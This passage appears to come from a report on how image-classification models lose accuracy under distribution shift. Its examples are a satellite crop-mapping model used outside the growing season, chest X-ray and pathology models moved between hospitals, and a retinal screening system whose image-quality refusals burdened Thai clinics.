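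A larger model helped but did not remove the problem. Prithvi-EO-2.0 was more accurate than its 100-million-parameter predecessor by 5.5 percentage points in the United States and 10.5 points in Europe.

### Changing the dates but not the place

Different crops can look alike on one date, but they sprout, turn green and ripen at different times, and the model relies on those changes to tell them apart. If its three images come from outside the growing season, much of that information is missing.

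To measure the effect of season, Kolluru and colleagues prepared two sets of images for each of eight sites, one from the local growing season and one from outside it. Both sets used the same place, year and reference map, so neither geography nor a change of map could explain a drop in performance. The table lists the in-season result first, then the out-of-season result. The last column is a measure of uncertainty, explained below.

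| Site | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Monte Carlo entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84.4% → 35.9% | 84.6% → 76.0% | 0.004 → 0.401 | 0.484 → 0.763 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76.1% → 10.2% | 77.9% → 56.5% | 0.027 → 0.463 | 0.676 → 1.239 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 68.8% → 55.9% | 65.8% → 63.5% | 0.030 → 0.076 | 1.052 → 1.119 |
| Dimmitt, Texas | 45.5% → 22.9% | 56.8% → 52.4% | 0.113 → 0.295 | 1.258 → 1.361 |
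| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69.0% → 43.3% | 74.9% → 61.9% | 0.059 → 0.185 | 0.773 → 1.086 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43.0% → 18.7% | 61.6% → 61.0% | 0.187 → 0.423 | 1.104 → 1.165 |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56.2% → 53.2% | 58.9% → 56.0% | 0.032 → 0.028 | 1.142 → 1.315 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 64.2% → 47.7% | 66.6% → 60.6% | 0.025 → 0.129 | 0.898 → 1.205 |

Accuracy fell at all eight sites, by 27 percentage points on average, while average confidence fell by only 7. Calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose everywhere except Thizy. Thizy and Wichita Falls, whose dates were closest to the growing season, lost the least accuracy.

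The maps contained large areas of confident error, meaning pixels that were wrong although the model's confidence was at least 50%, which is not a very high threshold. Out of season, these pixels covered from 12% of the scene at Thizy to 51% at Kearney and Urbana. In season, the model was wrong on only about 16% of Kearney at any confidence level, so most of its confident errors there were new. The class "other" grew from under 1% of the Kearney scene to 39%. Almost none of those pixels were correct, yet the model's average confidence in them was 77%.

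The errors were concentrated in the crops. Their F1 scores fell to 12–19% of in-season values, while scores for open water, natural vegetation and built-up or bare land fell only to 66–93%. A user who checked the map only against lakes and towns would have found it reasonably accurate, since a lake can be recognized in any month.

The model also had no direct information about the date. The underlying foundation model can take location and date as extra inputs, but the developers left the coordinates blank when they trained the crop version, and Kolluru and colleagues supplied neither. Such information might help. In *Using Multiple Input Modalities Can Improve Data-Efficiency and O.O.D. Generalization*, Rao and Rolf (2025) found that adding map layers or location data to satellite images helped most when labels were scarce and when the test area lay outside the training area. In one such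 land-cover test, location data raised a network's F1 score from 50.2% to 54.1% when it trained on 5% of the images, but only from 64.1% to 65.2% when it trained on all of them. Adding location data to the crop model would require retraining it.

### What Monte Carlo dropout measures

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same image through the network many times, which produces slightly different probabilities each time. If p⁽ᵗ⁾ₖ is the probability of class k on pass t, out of T passes, the method averages the passes and calculates the entropy of the average:

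p̄ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ p⁽ᵗ⁾ₖ  H = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. With 13 classes, the maximum is ln 13, or about 2.56. Kolluru and colleagues used 20 passes and switched off 10% of the units in each one.

Two things can raise this number without much change in ordinary confidence. One is disagreement between passes. If half the passes give corn 90% and soybeans 10%, and the other half give the reverse, each pass looks confident, but the average is 50% for each crop. Entropy rises from 0.33 for a single pass to 0.69 for the average. Such disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the image.

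Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top class has 60%. If a second class has the other 40%, the entropy is 0.67. If four other classes have 10% each, it is 1.23. Confidence is 60% in both cases because it is just the top class's probability.

Entropy rose at all eight sites, including Thizy, where calibration error barely changed. Kolluru and colleagues conclude that entropy flagged every loss of accuracy and that ordinary confidence failed to do so at seven sites. But they counted any rise in entropy as a success, while they judged confidence by whether calibration error had grown. Average confidence also fell at all eight sites, so by the standard applied to entropy, it would have registered every shift. The problem is that it fell far too little to match the loss of accuracy.

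Dropout may have contributed little. The released model has dropout only in its final part, the prediction head, and individual passes gave the same label as the ordinary output on 98% to 99.6% of pixels. Most of the rise in entropy therefore probably came from probability spreading over more classes, which the ordinary output would also show. Calculating the entropy of the ordinary output would test this and take little computation.

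### Is a rise in entropy enough for an alarm?

A user in a new country has only one set of images and has to decide whether its entropy is too high. The paired tests are less encouraging for this purpose because the two entropy ranges overlap heavily. Entropy ranged from 0.484 to 1.258 in season and from 0.763 to 1.361 out of season.

An alarm set at an entropy of 1.07 would catch seven of the eight mistimed sets of images, with false alarms on three of the eight good ones. It would miss Kearney, where the model misclassified half the scene with high confidence. Lowering the threshold to 0.76 would catch Kearney but raise false alarms on six of the eight good sets. Kearney's mistimed images had lower entropy than most sites' good ones, probably because some landscapes are easier for the model to classify.

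Across the 16 sets of images in the table, a randomly chosen mistimed set has higher entropy than a randomly chosen good set 78% of the time (an AUROC of 0.78) and lower average confidence 75% of the time (an AUROC of 0.75). With so few sites, that difference is not meaningful, so the published data give no good reason to prefer entropy as an alarm.

Comparing each site's entropy with its own in-season value works much better, since entropy rose out of season in every pair. But this requires a trusted baseline from the same place, and a user who knows which images are in season already knows which are not. The size of the rise is also a poor predictor of how much accuracy falls. Entropy rose by 0.17 at Thizy, where accuracy fell by 3 points, and by 0.06 at Giurgiu, where accuracy fell by 24 points.

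Kolluru and colleagues also suggest ensembles, which average the outputs of several trained models. Lehmann and colleagues found that neither ensembles nor temperature scaling prevented calibration from getting worse on degraded satellite images. A more elaborate probabilistic method roughly halved calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. In all these tests, the main part of the network was fixed and only the small classifier on top varied. Dropout in the prediction head has the same limitation. In models pretrained on satellite images, the internal description of an image changed less under degradation than in models pretrained on ordinary photographs, although it lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The final classifier may therefore receive little sign that anything is wrong, even when the outputs of many versions of it are averaged.

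A system could catch this failure by checking the input instead of the model's output. It could compare each satellite image's date with a local crop calendar to find images from the wrong season. This check would be only as reliable as the calendar, which may be poor where farming is least documented.

### Two repairs without retraining

**Choosing the dates.** Kolluru and colleagues tried 818 combinations of image dates at 20 sites. For combinations within the growing season, average accuracy rose from 49% with images about 15 days apart to almost 60% at 75 days, but changed little between 45 and 90 days. Images taken too close together are nearly duplicates, so they show little of the crop's growth. The best spacing was 75 days for corn and soybeans, 90 for wheat and mixed farming, and 60 for cotton and sorghum.

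This repair is a problem for anyone who needs a map quickly. With images 75 days apart, the full set takes 150 days to collect. A map made partway through the season can't use later images, and spacing the images less than 30 days apart lowers accuracy by about 11 points.

The team reduced the number of classes by merging the pairs that the model confused most often: forest with wetlands, alfalfa with idle cropland, and sorghum with "other". The merge changes only the labels on the finished map.

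| Region | Accuracy with 13 classes | Gain | Accuracy with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.6% | 2.0 points | 66.6% |
| South America | 55.2% | 11.1 points | 66.3% |
| Canada | 45.7% | 19.2 points | 64.9% |
| Europe | 40.2% | 4.0 points | 44.2% |

Accuracy rose at all 37 events, by 8.4 points on average. An increase was expected because merging two classes can turn errors into correct answers but never the reverse. With ten classes, Canada and South America almost match the United States, so nearly all of their apparent deficit came from three class distinctions. Europe still trails the United States by 22 points.

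Kolluru and colleagues chose the merges by looking at errors on the same 37 events, so the gain on new sites could be smaller. They describe the merge as an improvement without a trade-off, but someone estimating water use may need to know whether a field holds alfalfa or nothing. The equivalent merge in target recognition would be to report "tank" instead of "T-72".

### Season or geography?

Kolluru and colleagues argue that much of the apparent decline between continents comes from badly timed images, not from the move itself. The paired tests show that bad timing can ruin a map, but not how much of the American–European gap it explains. Timing could explain the gap only if the European images in the main comparison were worse timed than the American ones.

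The pairs give some evidence against this explanation. In season, the four American sites averaged 69% and the two European ones 50%, a gap of 19 points, compared with 24 in the full comparison. Two European sites are too few for a firm estimate, but both were in the better half of the nine in Europe, and correct timing did not bring them close to the American average. At Kearney and Urbana, in-season accuracy was the same as in the main comparison, so that comparison had already used good dates there.

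The reference maps also complicate the results, because accuracy here means agreement with a regional map, and each region's map has its own errors and definitions. The model learned its classes from American examples, so they probably fit the American map best. The researchers had to translate the other maps' classes into the model's 13 and leave out pixels whose class had no equivalent.

A rough calculation shows how much map errors could matter. The makers of the European map report that it is about 80% accurate. Suppose the model were right on 65% of European pixels, as it appeared to be in the United States, and the map were wrong at random on 20% of them, with its errors spread evenly over the other 12 classes. The measured agreement would be

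0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20/12 ≈ 0.53

Map errors of this kind could therefore produce about half of the fall from 65% to 40%. Their real share is probably smaller, because errors in the American map also lower the American score. Differences in class definitions could also contribute to the fall, but merging three pairs of classes raised the European score only slightly, which suggests that those pairs are not the main cause in Europe.

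In *BELDE*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) trained land-cover models on about 870,000 European image patches, then tested them in other regions. The F1 score fell from 83.0% in Europe to 66.4% in California and Nevada and 58.3% in South Korea. Neither a change of map nor a poor choice of dates can explain the drop, because all the labels come from one global map and each image combines a whole year of observations.

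Some of that drop could have other causes. The global map may be less accurate in some regions than in others, and the mix of land cover differs. The European test patches don't overlap the training patches but can lie right next to them, which probably raises the European score. Still, the loss is large, at 17 to 25 points, and land-cover classes were the least affected by bad timing in the crop study, so geography seems to matter a good deal even when the season is right. To find out how much it matters for crops, researchers would need to choose the best dates at every site and compare the model's labels with field surveys instead of regional maps.

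## Medical imaging models moved between hospitals

Hospitals differ in many of the ways that theaters do. Each has its own scanners, procedures, patients and disease rates. One hospital may X-ray mostly outpatients standing at a fixed machine, while another uses a portable machine at the bedsides of people too ill to move. When a model is moved between the two, its input images and the frequency of each class change at the same time. Hospitals also keep radiologists' reports and later diagnoses, which researchers can use to find out why a model failed.

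### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used the Indiana images only for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test sets, so near-duplicate images could not raise the scores on the NIH and Mount Sinai tests. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it.

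| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled images, but only 0.733 on one hospital's images and 0.805 on the other's. Networks trained at a single hospital did about as well on their own patients, so the extra images had not made the network noticeably better at recognizing pneumonia at either hospital. Most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart, which raised the pooled score because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, based on hospital alone, scored 0.861 on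 the pooled images.

Pooling may still have helped in Indiana, where the combined network did best. But the Indiana data include only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined network's score of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

A separate network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Cropping out the metal token described earlier would not have prevented this, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

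Shortcuts can also form within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly sorted all 6,254 portable X-rays by whether they were taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored one department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41%) than in the emergency department (33%), so the make of the machine predicted disease. The researchers discovered the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

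### How disease rates turn the hospital into a cue

Suppose hospitals A and B each take chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, of whom 90 at A and 10 at B have pneumonia. Suppose also that a model scores patients only by hospital, giving everyone at A the higher score. Its AUROC is the average of the share of sick patients who are at A and the share of healthy patients who are at B.

½ × (90/100 + 990/1,900) ≈ 0.71

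Knowing the hospital also helps a model that does look at the lungs. Suppose a hazy patch is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. By Bayes' rule, the chance of pneumonia given the patch is 450/(450 + 910), or 33%, at A and 50/(50 + 990), or 5%, at B. A model that gives these different answers for the same patch is therefore correct at both hospitals. It would be wrong at a hospital C that has A's machines but B's disease rate, where it would give 33% when the right answer is 5%.

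Zech and colleagues tested this effect with five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, but the researchers varied how many of the sick came from each hospital. The third column applies the formula above to their rates.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC from the hospital alone | Network's AUROC, both hospitals | Network's AUROC, Indiana |
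|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal disease rates had the lowest score at home and the highest in Indiana. With so few Indiana cases, the differences within the last column are uncertain, but the growing gap between home and Indiana scores is clear. A developer can reduce this problem by balancing the rates before training. An army that pools images from several ranges could similarly keep tanks at the same share of the vehicles from each range.

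Part of Mount Sinai's high rate came from its labels. The software that read its radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Moving a model between the hospitals therefore also involved some concept shift.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early X-ray datasets for detecting COVID-19 had the most extreme version of this problem. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a typical one, with 408 positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on this dataset lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

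To test for a shortcut, the researchers swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. On the negative image, the new marker multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in log odds). On the positive image, the swap cut the odds by a factor of about 280. Random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Networks trained on the Valencia data also did well on Valencia images and badly on images from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative training images came from the same region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* offers some evidence that careful curation helps. It found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection from computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could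 still contain other shortcuts.

DeGrave and colleagues also showed that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Their networks could recognize a patient's sex in both collections. If men were more likely to test positive everywhere, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the test at a new hospital. Testing at a held-out hospital or in a held-out theater reveals only the shortcuts that stop working there.

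### Recent tests at new hospitals

Newer models still tend to lose accuracy at new hospitals, but the size of the loss varies widely. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* reported drops of only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUROC when networks trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital were tested on images from NIH and Stanford. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a benchmark covering four countries, reported drops of 20 to 30 points, and *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reported an average drop of 12 points.

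A small drop in AUROC can hide a large problem, because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A clinic must choose a threshold and act on every score above it. If a new scanner raises everyone's score equally, the ranking stays the same, but many more healthy people cross the threshold. Something like this seems to happen often. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models across public X-ray collections and found that they usually kept their sensitivity (the share of sick patients they flag) but lost specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear). *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a case in which specificity fell from 94% to 70% in a group of older trauma patients while sensitivity was stable.

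*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes an AI system that, at the vendor's threshold, would have called back 48.3% of the women in one regional breast screening program in Britain. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the rate, even though the women and the hospitals had not changed. The program therefore needed a separate threshold for each software version.

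Staff could notice that jump without waiting for a diagnosis, by counting the women the system flags. Cancer rates in a screening program change slowly, so a sudden tripling in flags almost certainly comes from the equipment or the model. A similar jump in tank detections would be harder to interpret, because more tanks may have arrived.

Google's mammography system did better. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports its results on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each image, and its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the radiologist's 95.2%. Researchers then ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The data had shifted, and the threshold needed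 recalibration despite the system's good performance on past images.

The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* found that commercial systems for detecting brain bleeding also had lower sensitivity in clinical use than in validation studies, by about 8 percentage points. For epidural bleeding, which occurs between the skull and the membrane around the brain, sensitivity was 13 points lower.

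### Did foundation models narrow the gap?

Medical foundation models have narrowed the gap for some tasks, but many still encode which hospital an image came from. Researchers have studied this most closely in pathology, where hospitals stain and scan tissue slides differently and a model turns each patch of a slide into a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), the embeddings from nine of ten models grouped patches more by hospital than by cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models in which none was fully robust, though those with more training data tended to do better.

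A classifier could ignore the hospital information in an embedding. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested this by making the hospital an increasingly good predictor of the diagnosis, much as Zech and colleagues had done. Most classifiers got worse as the link grew stronger, so they were using the hospital as a shortcut. CONCH and KEEP, two models pretrained on both images and text, remained robust on breast cancer slides. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), further training raised every tested model's score on a robustness index, most to near 0.9, and only slightly reduced their ability to distinguish tissue classes.

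EAGLE is a pathology model that transferred well. It examines an ordinary slide of a lung tumor and predicts whether the tumor has a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment. Its developers fine-tuned a pathology foundation model for this task. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports an average AUROC of 0.861 on patient groups outside its training data. An independent test, *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, confirmed that EAGLE works well in American and European groups, where it could cut immediate genetic tests by up to 57%. It was less accurate in Asian patients and in samples from the lining of the lungs. A rival system that used a foundation model without fine-tuning got worse in new settings.

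Evidence from radiology is less favorable to foundation models alone as a remedy. In the Boston X-ray experiment, a network pretrained on ordinary labeled photographs transferred about as well as networks built on DINOv3, a newer foundation model. In the four-country mammography benchmark, careful fine-tuning of ordinary networks could reverse a foundation model's reported advantage.

Foundation models seem to make local retraining easier. For *nnFoundation* (2026), outside institutions adapted pretrained 3D models to their own scans, and pretraining helped most where they had little data. This is good evidence that a hospital can adapt such a model with fewer examples, but it doesn't show that a hospital can use a finished model unchanged. In Thailand, an earlier study cited in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) found that local adaptation closed much of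 the performance gap for chest X-rays.

Large pretraining collections also make it harder to find a new hospital for testing. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of tuberculosis screening, could not count one model's result as independent because its developers had used the same Vietnamese X-ray collection. For several other models, public documentation did not show whether the results were independent.

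### Whether a hospital would notice COVID-19

Conditions can also change at a hospital where a model already works. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They studied a model that recognized 14 findings, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system near Toronto. They tracked the model's AUROC over time and, separately, used a statistical test to compare recent images and model outputs with earlier ones.

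Average AUROC across the 14 findings stayed roughly level through the first wave of the pandemic. The statistical test detected the change, but with a delay.

The stable AUROC does not mean that the model could handle COVID-19, which was not one of its 14 findings. A model can recognize enlarged hearts as well as before and still have no label for the new disease. AUROC also does not reflect how common a finding is, and averaging can hide a change in any single finding. Software produced the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and a new disease could have introduced errors there too. But the statistical test showed only that the data had changed, not that patients were at greater risk.

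The test also needed large samples. To simulate other changes, Kore and colleagues replaced part of a sample with images of patients from one group. With 4,000 images per sample, the test detected a change when images of men replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images, it did not detect even a 50% replacement. The COVID-19 experiment used samples of 500, so the pandemic probably changed the images much more than these simulations did. The hospital system supplied about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, and a hospital with a tenth of that volume would need about ten months to collect as many.

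The test's sensitivity also varied by age group. It detected a change when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. A hospital could therefore miss a change that mainly affected its older patients.

### What hospitals have that armed forces usually lack

A hospital can often find out whether a model was right. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious mass is cancer, and routine follow-up can reveal cancers that both the radiologist and the model missed. In the British mammography study, the AI flagged 25% of the cancers that women developed between screenings. Researchers could calculate this only because the health service recorded those later diagnoses. An army has no comparable record of the vehicles its software missed.

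Patients also don't change their appearance to defeat a model, so a new threshold for a mammography machine should work until the equipment, the software or the population changes.

Even with these advantages, monitoring is at an early stage. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe efforts to monitor 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic developed and deployed, and note that few hospitals have published practical experience with monitoring. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm, which can miss a problem until it has affected patients.

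The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommended in draft guidance in January 2025 that manufacturers have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan" to identify and respond to changes (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

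The FDA has also asked the public how monitoring should work, including what to measure, which records to use and what size or kind of decline should trigger a response, according to a summary by 24x7. The agency described the request as a basis for discussion, not a change in policy. In August 2026, it opened a similar consultation on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In a December blog post, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) reports that the agency has commissioned a system to track AI devices in use. More than 1,600 such devices have FDA authorization, and regulators have had no central way to see how they perform after release.

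## Retinal screening in Thai clinics, where the system could refuse an image

The hospital models described above gave a result for every image, however poor, but Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease gave none if a photograph of the retina fell below a quality threshold. Researchers call this abstention, and they call the share of cases that a system does answer its coverage. A team from Google studied the system in working clinics in Thailand and recorded the problems the refusals caused for nurses and patients.

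### The system and its quality check

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if not found early. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. The health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year.

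Nurses took the photographs, and specialists elsewhere read them. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe nurses who could tell that a retina looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They usually emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the answers took another week or two. According to MIT Technology Review, the process could take up to 10 weeks.

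Google's system looks for signs such as blocked or leaking blood vessels, and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes. In development, its accuracy was above 90%. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, had also compared deep learning with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening program, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. That test is good evidence about performance on clear Thai photographs, but it can't show how many photographs the system would refuse, because it left out the unclear ones.

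The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans, so its accuracy on dark or blurred ones was doubtful. The quality check kept the model from giving unreliable results on those scans.

### Refusals in 11 clinics

Beede's team spent eight months observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The system refused more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, gives a range of 8% to 39% for the refusal rate. If that is the range between clinics, as seems likely, the same software accepted 92% of images in one clinic and 61% in another.

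Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that lighting varied between clinics and that blur or dark areas can hide parts of the retina the system needs to give a definite result.

Slow internet connections made things worse, because the system processed images in the cloud. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. With one photograph per eye, uploads alone would limit a clinic to 20 to 30 patients an hour, and outages could slow screening much further. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

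Under the original protocol, a patient whose image the system refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Refusals frustrated nurses, especially when they saw no sign of disease in the image, and they sometimes lost time retaking or editing it. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral would be a hardship.

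The share of patients affected may have been higher than the share of images refused. If the system refused 21% of images and each patient had two, it would refuse at least one image for 38% of patients (1 − 0.79²), assuming the two refusals were independent. They probably weren't, since the same nurse took both photographs in the same room, so the share of patients affected would be between 21% and 38%.

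The team changed the protocol during the study. Eye specialists began reviewing refused images alongside the patients' medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it. This made a refusal much less of a burden for most patients without requiring a change to the software or its threshold.

### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) measured the system's accuracy in a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. This is almost certainly the study that Beede's team worked alongside. The system gave its results on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The table compares the system's results and the regional specialists' judgments with those of a separate panel of specialists.

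| Vision-threatening disease | Google's system | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The system found more of the serious disease than the specialists did, with about the same rate of false alarms, so its accuracy held up in the clinics. The problem Beede's team saw was coverage, which a table like this doesn't show. The study also excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph at all.

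In total, 31.5% of patients received a referral for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. That combined figure doesn't show how many people had to travel only because of a poor photograph. If Thailand screened 60% of 4.5 million patients and referred the same share, it would make about 850,000 referrals a year. With 200 retinal specialists working 250 days a year, each would have to see about 17 new patients a day. Every additional percentage point of patients referred because of image quality would add 27,000 visits a year.

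In their comment on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022), Yuan and Lee call several of the system's advantages "implied but unproven", including better attendance at follow-up appointments. They also note that the graders in Thailand's national program are not retina specialists, so a wider rollout might have a weaker safety net than the study did. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) has since provided some evidence on attendance, reporting that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up.

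Google has since moved from trials to licensing. In October 2024 it announced partners in India and Thailand that aim to provide 6 million free screenings over 10 years, once they have regulatory approval. In *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings*, Google's country director, Jackie Wang (2025), put the Thai target at about 1 million, or 100,000 a year in a country where 6 million people have diabetes. *Health ministry and Bayer push AI retinal screening* (2026), a press release carried in November by the Thai news site Sanook, gives a much larger target of 4 million people under an agreement between the health ministry and the drug company Bayer.

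All of these are targets, not results, and a screening target means little unless it specifies whether a refused photograph counts as a screening. Regular checks could show how often the system refuses photographs. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Google's system after deployment at Aravind Eye Hospital, using roughly 1% of its photographs. Reviewing a similar sample in Thailand could track refusals as well as errors.

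### How the safeguard became a burden

The quality check prevented unreliable answers, as its designers intended, but its threshold was not set for conditions in the clinics. As with the British mammography threshold, the same cutoff can give very different results when the images change. Suppose quality scores follow a bell curve and the threshold refuses the worst 3% of development images. If dim rooms and hurried nurses lower every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold would refuse 19% of clinic images.

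The threshold also didn't reflect what would happen after a refusal. In a laboratory test, a refused image drops out of the accuracy figure, so a stricter threshold can only look better or do no harm. In the clinics, the protocol meant that a patient whose image was refused had to travel to see a specialist, missing a day's work and taking an appointment that someone else could have used. Beede and colleagues describe this as a tension between the model's standards for data and what clinics with few resources could produce.

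A target recognizer could fail in the same way. If fog or snow makes images worse across a theater, an image-quality check designed on a clear desert range could send most of them to analysts, who have no more time than before. Someone has to estimate that workload before the move and decide what the analysts will do with the images.

### Was the system right to refuse?

One could argue that the system was right to refuse the images and that the clinics' process was at fault. A blurred photograph may hide disease, and a patient wrongly told they are healthy could lose their sight. On this view, the clinics need better lighting, better cameras and more training, and the threshold should stay where it is.

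Follow-up studies of other screening programs give this argument some support. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that 3,567 people had ungradable images at their first screening. At the next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had retinopathy, and 28.4% still had ungradable images. Clearing all of them on the basis of the first photograph would have been wrong.

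An unreadable photograph can also be a sign of another eye problem. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* found clouding of the lens in 285 of 412 ungradable images, and 85 of those eyes needed a cataract assessment. Better lighting would not have fixed those photographs, and the referral was useful even if the patient had no retinopathy.

But most people with ungradable images don't have the disease the screening is meant to find. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed up 799 such patients in a program for American Indians and Alaska Natives. At most about 6% had severe or advanced retinopathy or swelling of the central retina, a rate not substantially higher than among other patients. If Thai patients were similar, about 94 of every 100 people sent to a specialist because of a poor photograph would not have had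 sight-threatening diabetic disease, although some would have had cataracts.

There is also no single correct threshold for refusing an image. In a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, one grader rejected 105 images as ungradable. A second grader considered 46 of them gradable, and a third considered 34 gradable. Those two might not have graded the images correctly, but the disagreement shows that some of the Thai nurses' objections to refusals could have been reasonable.

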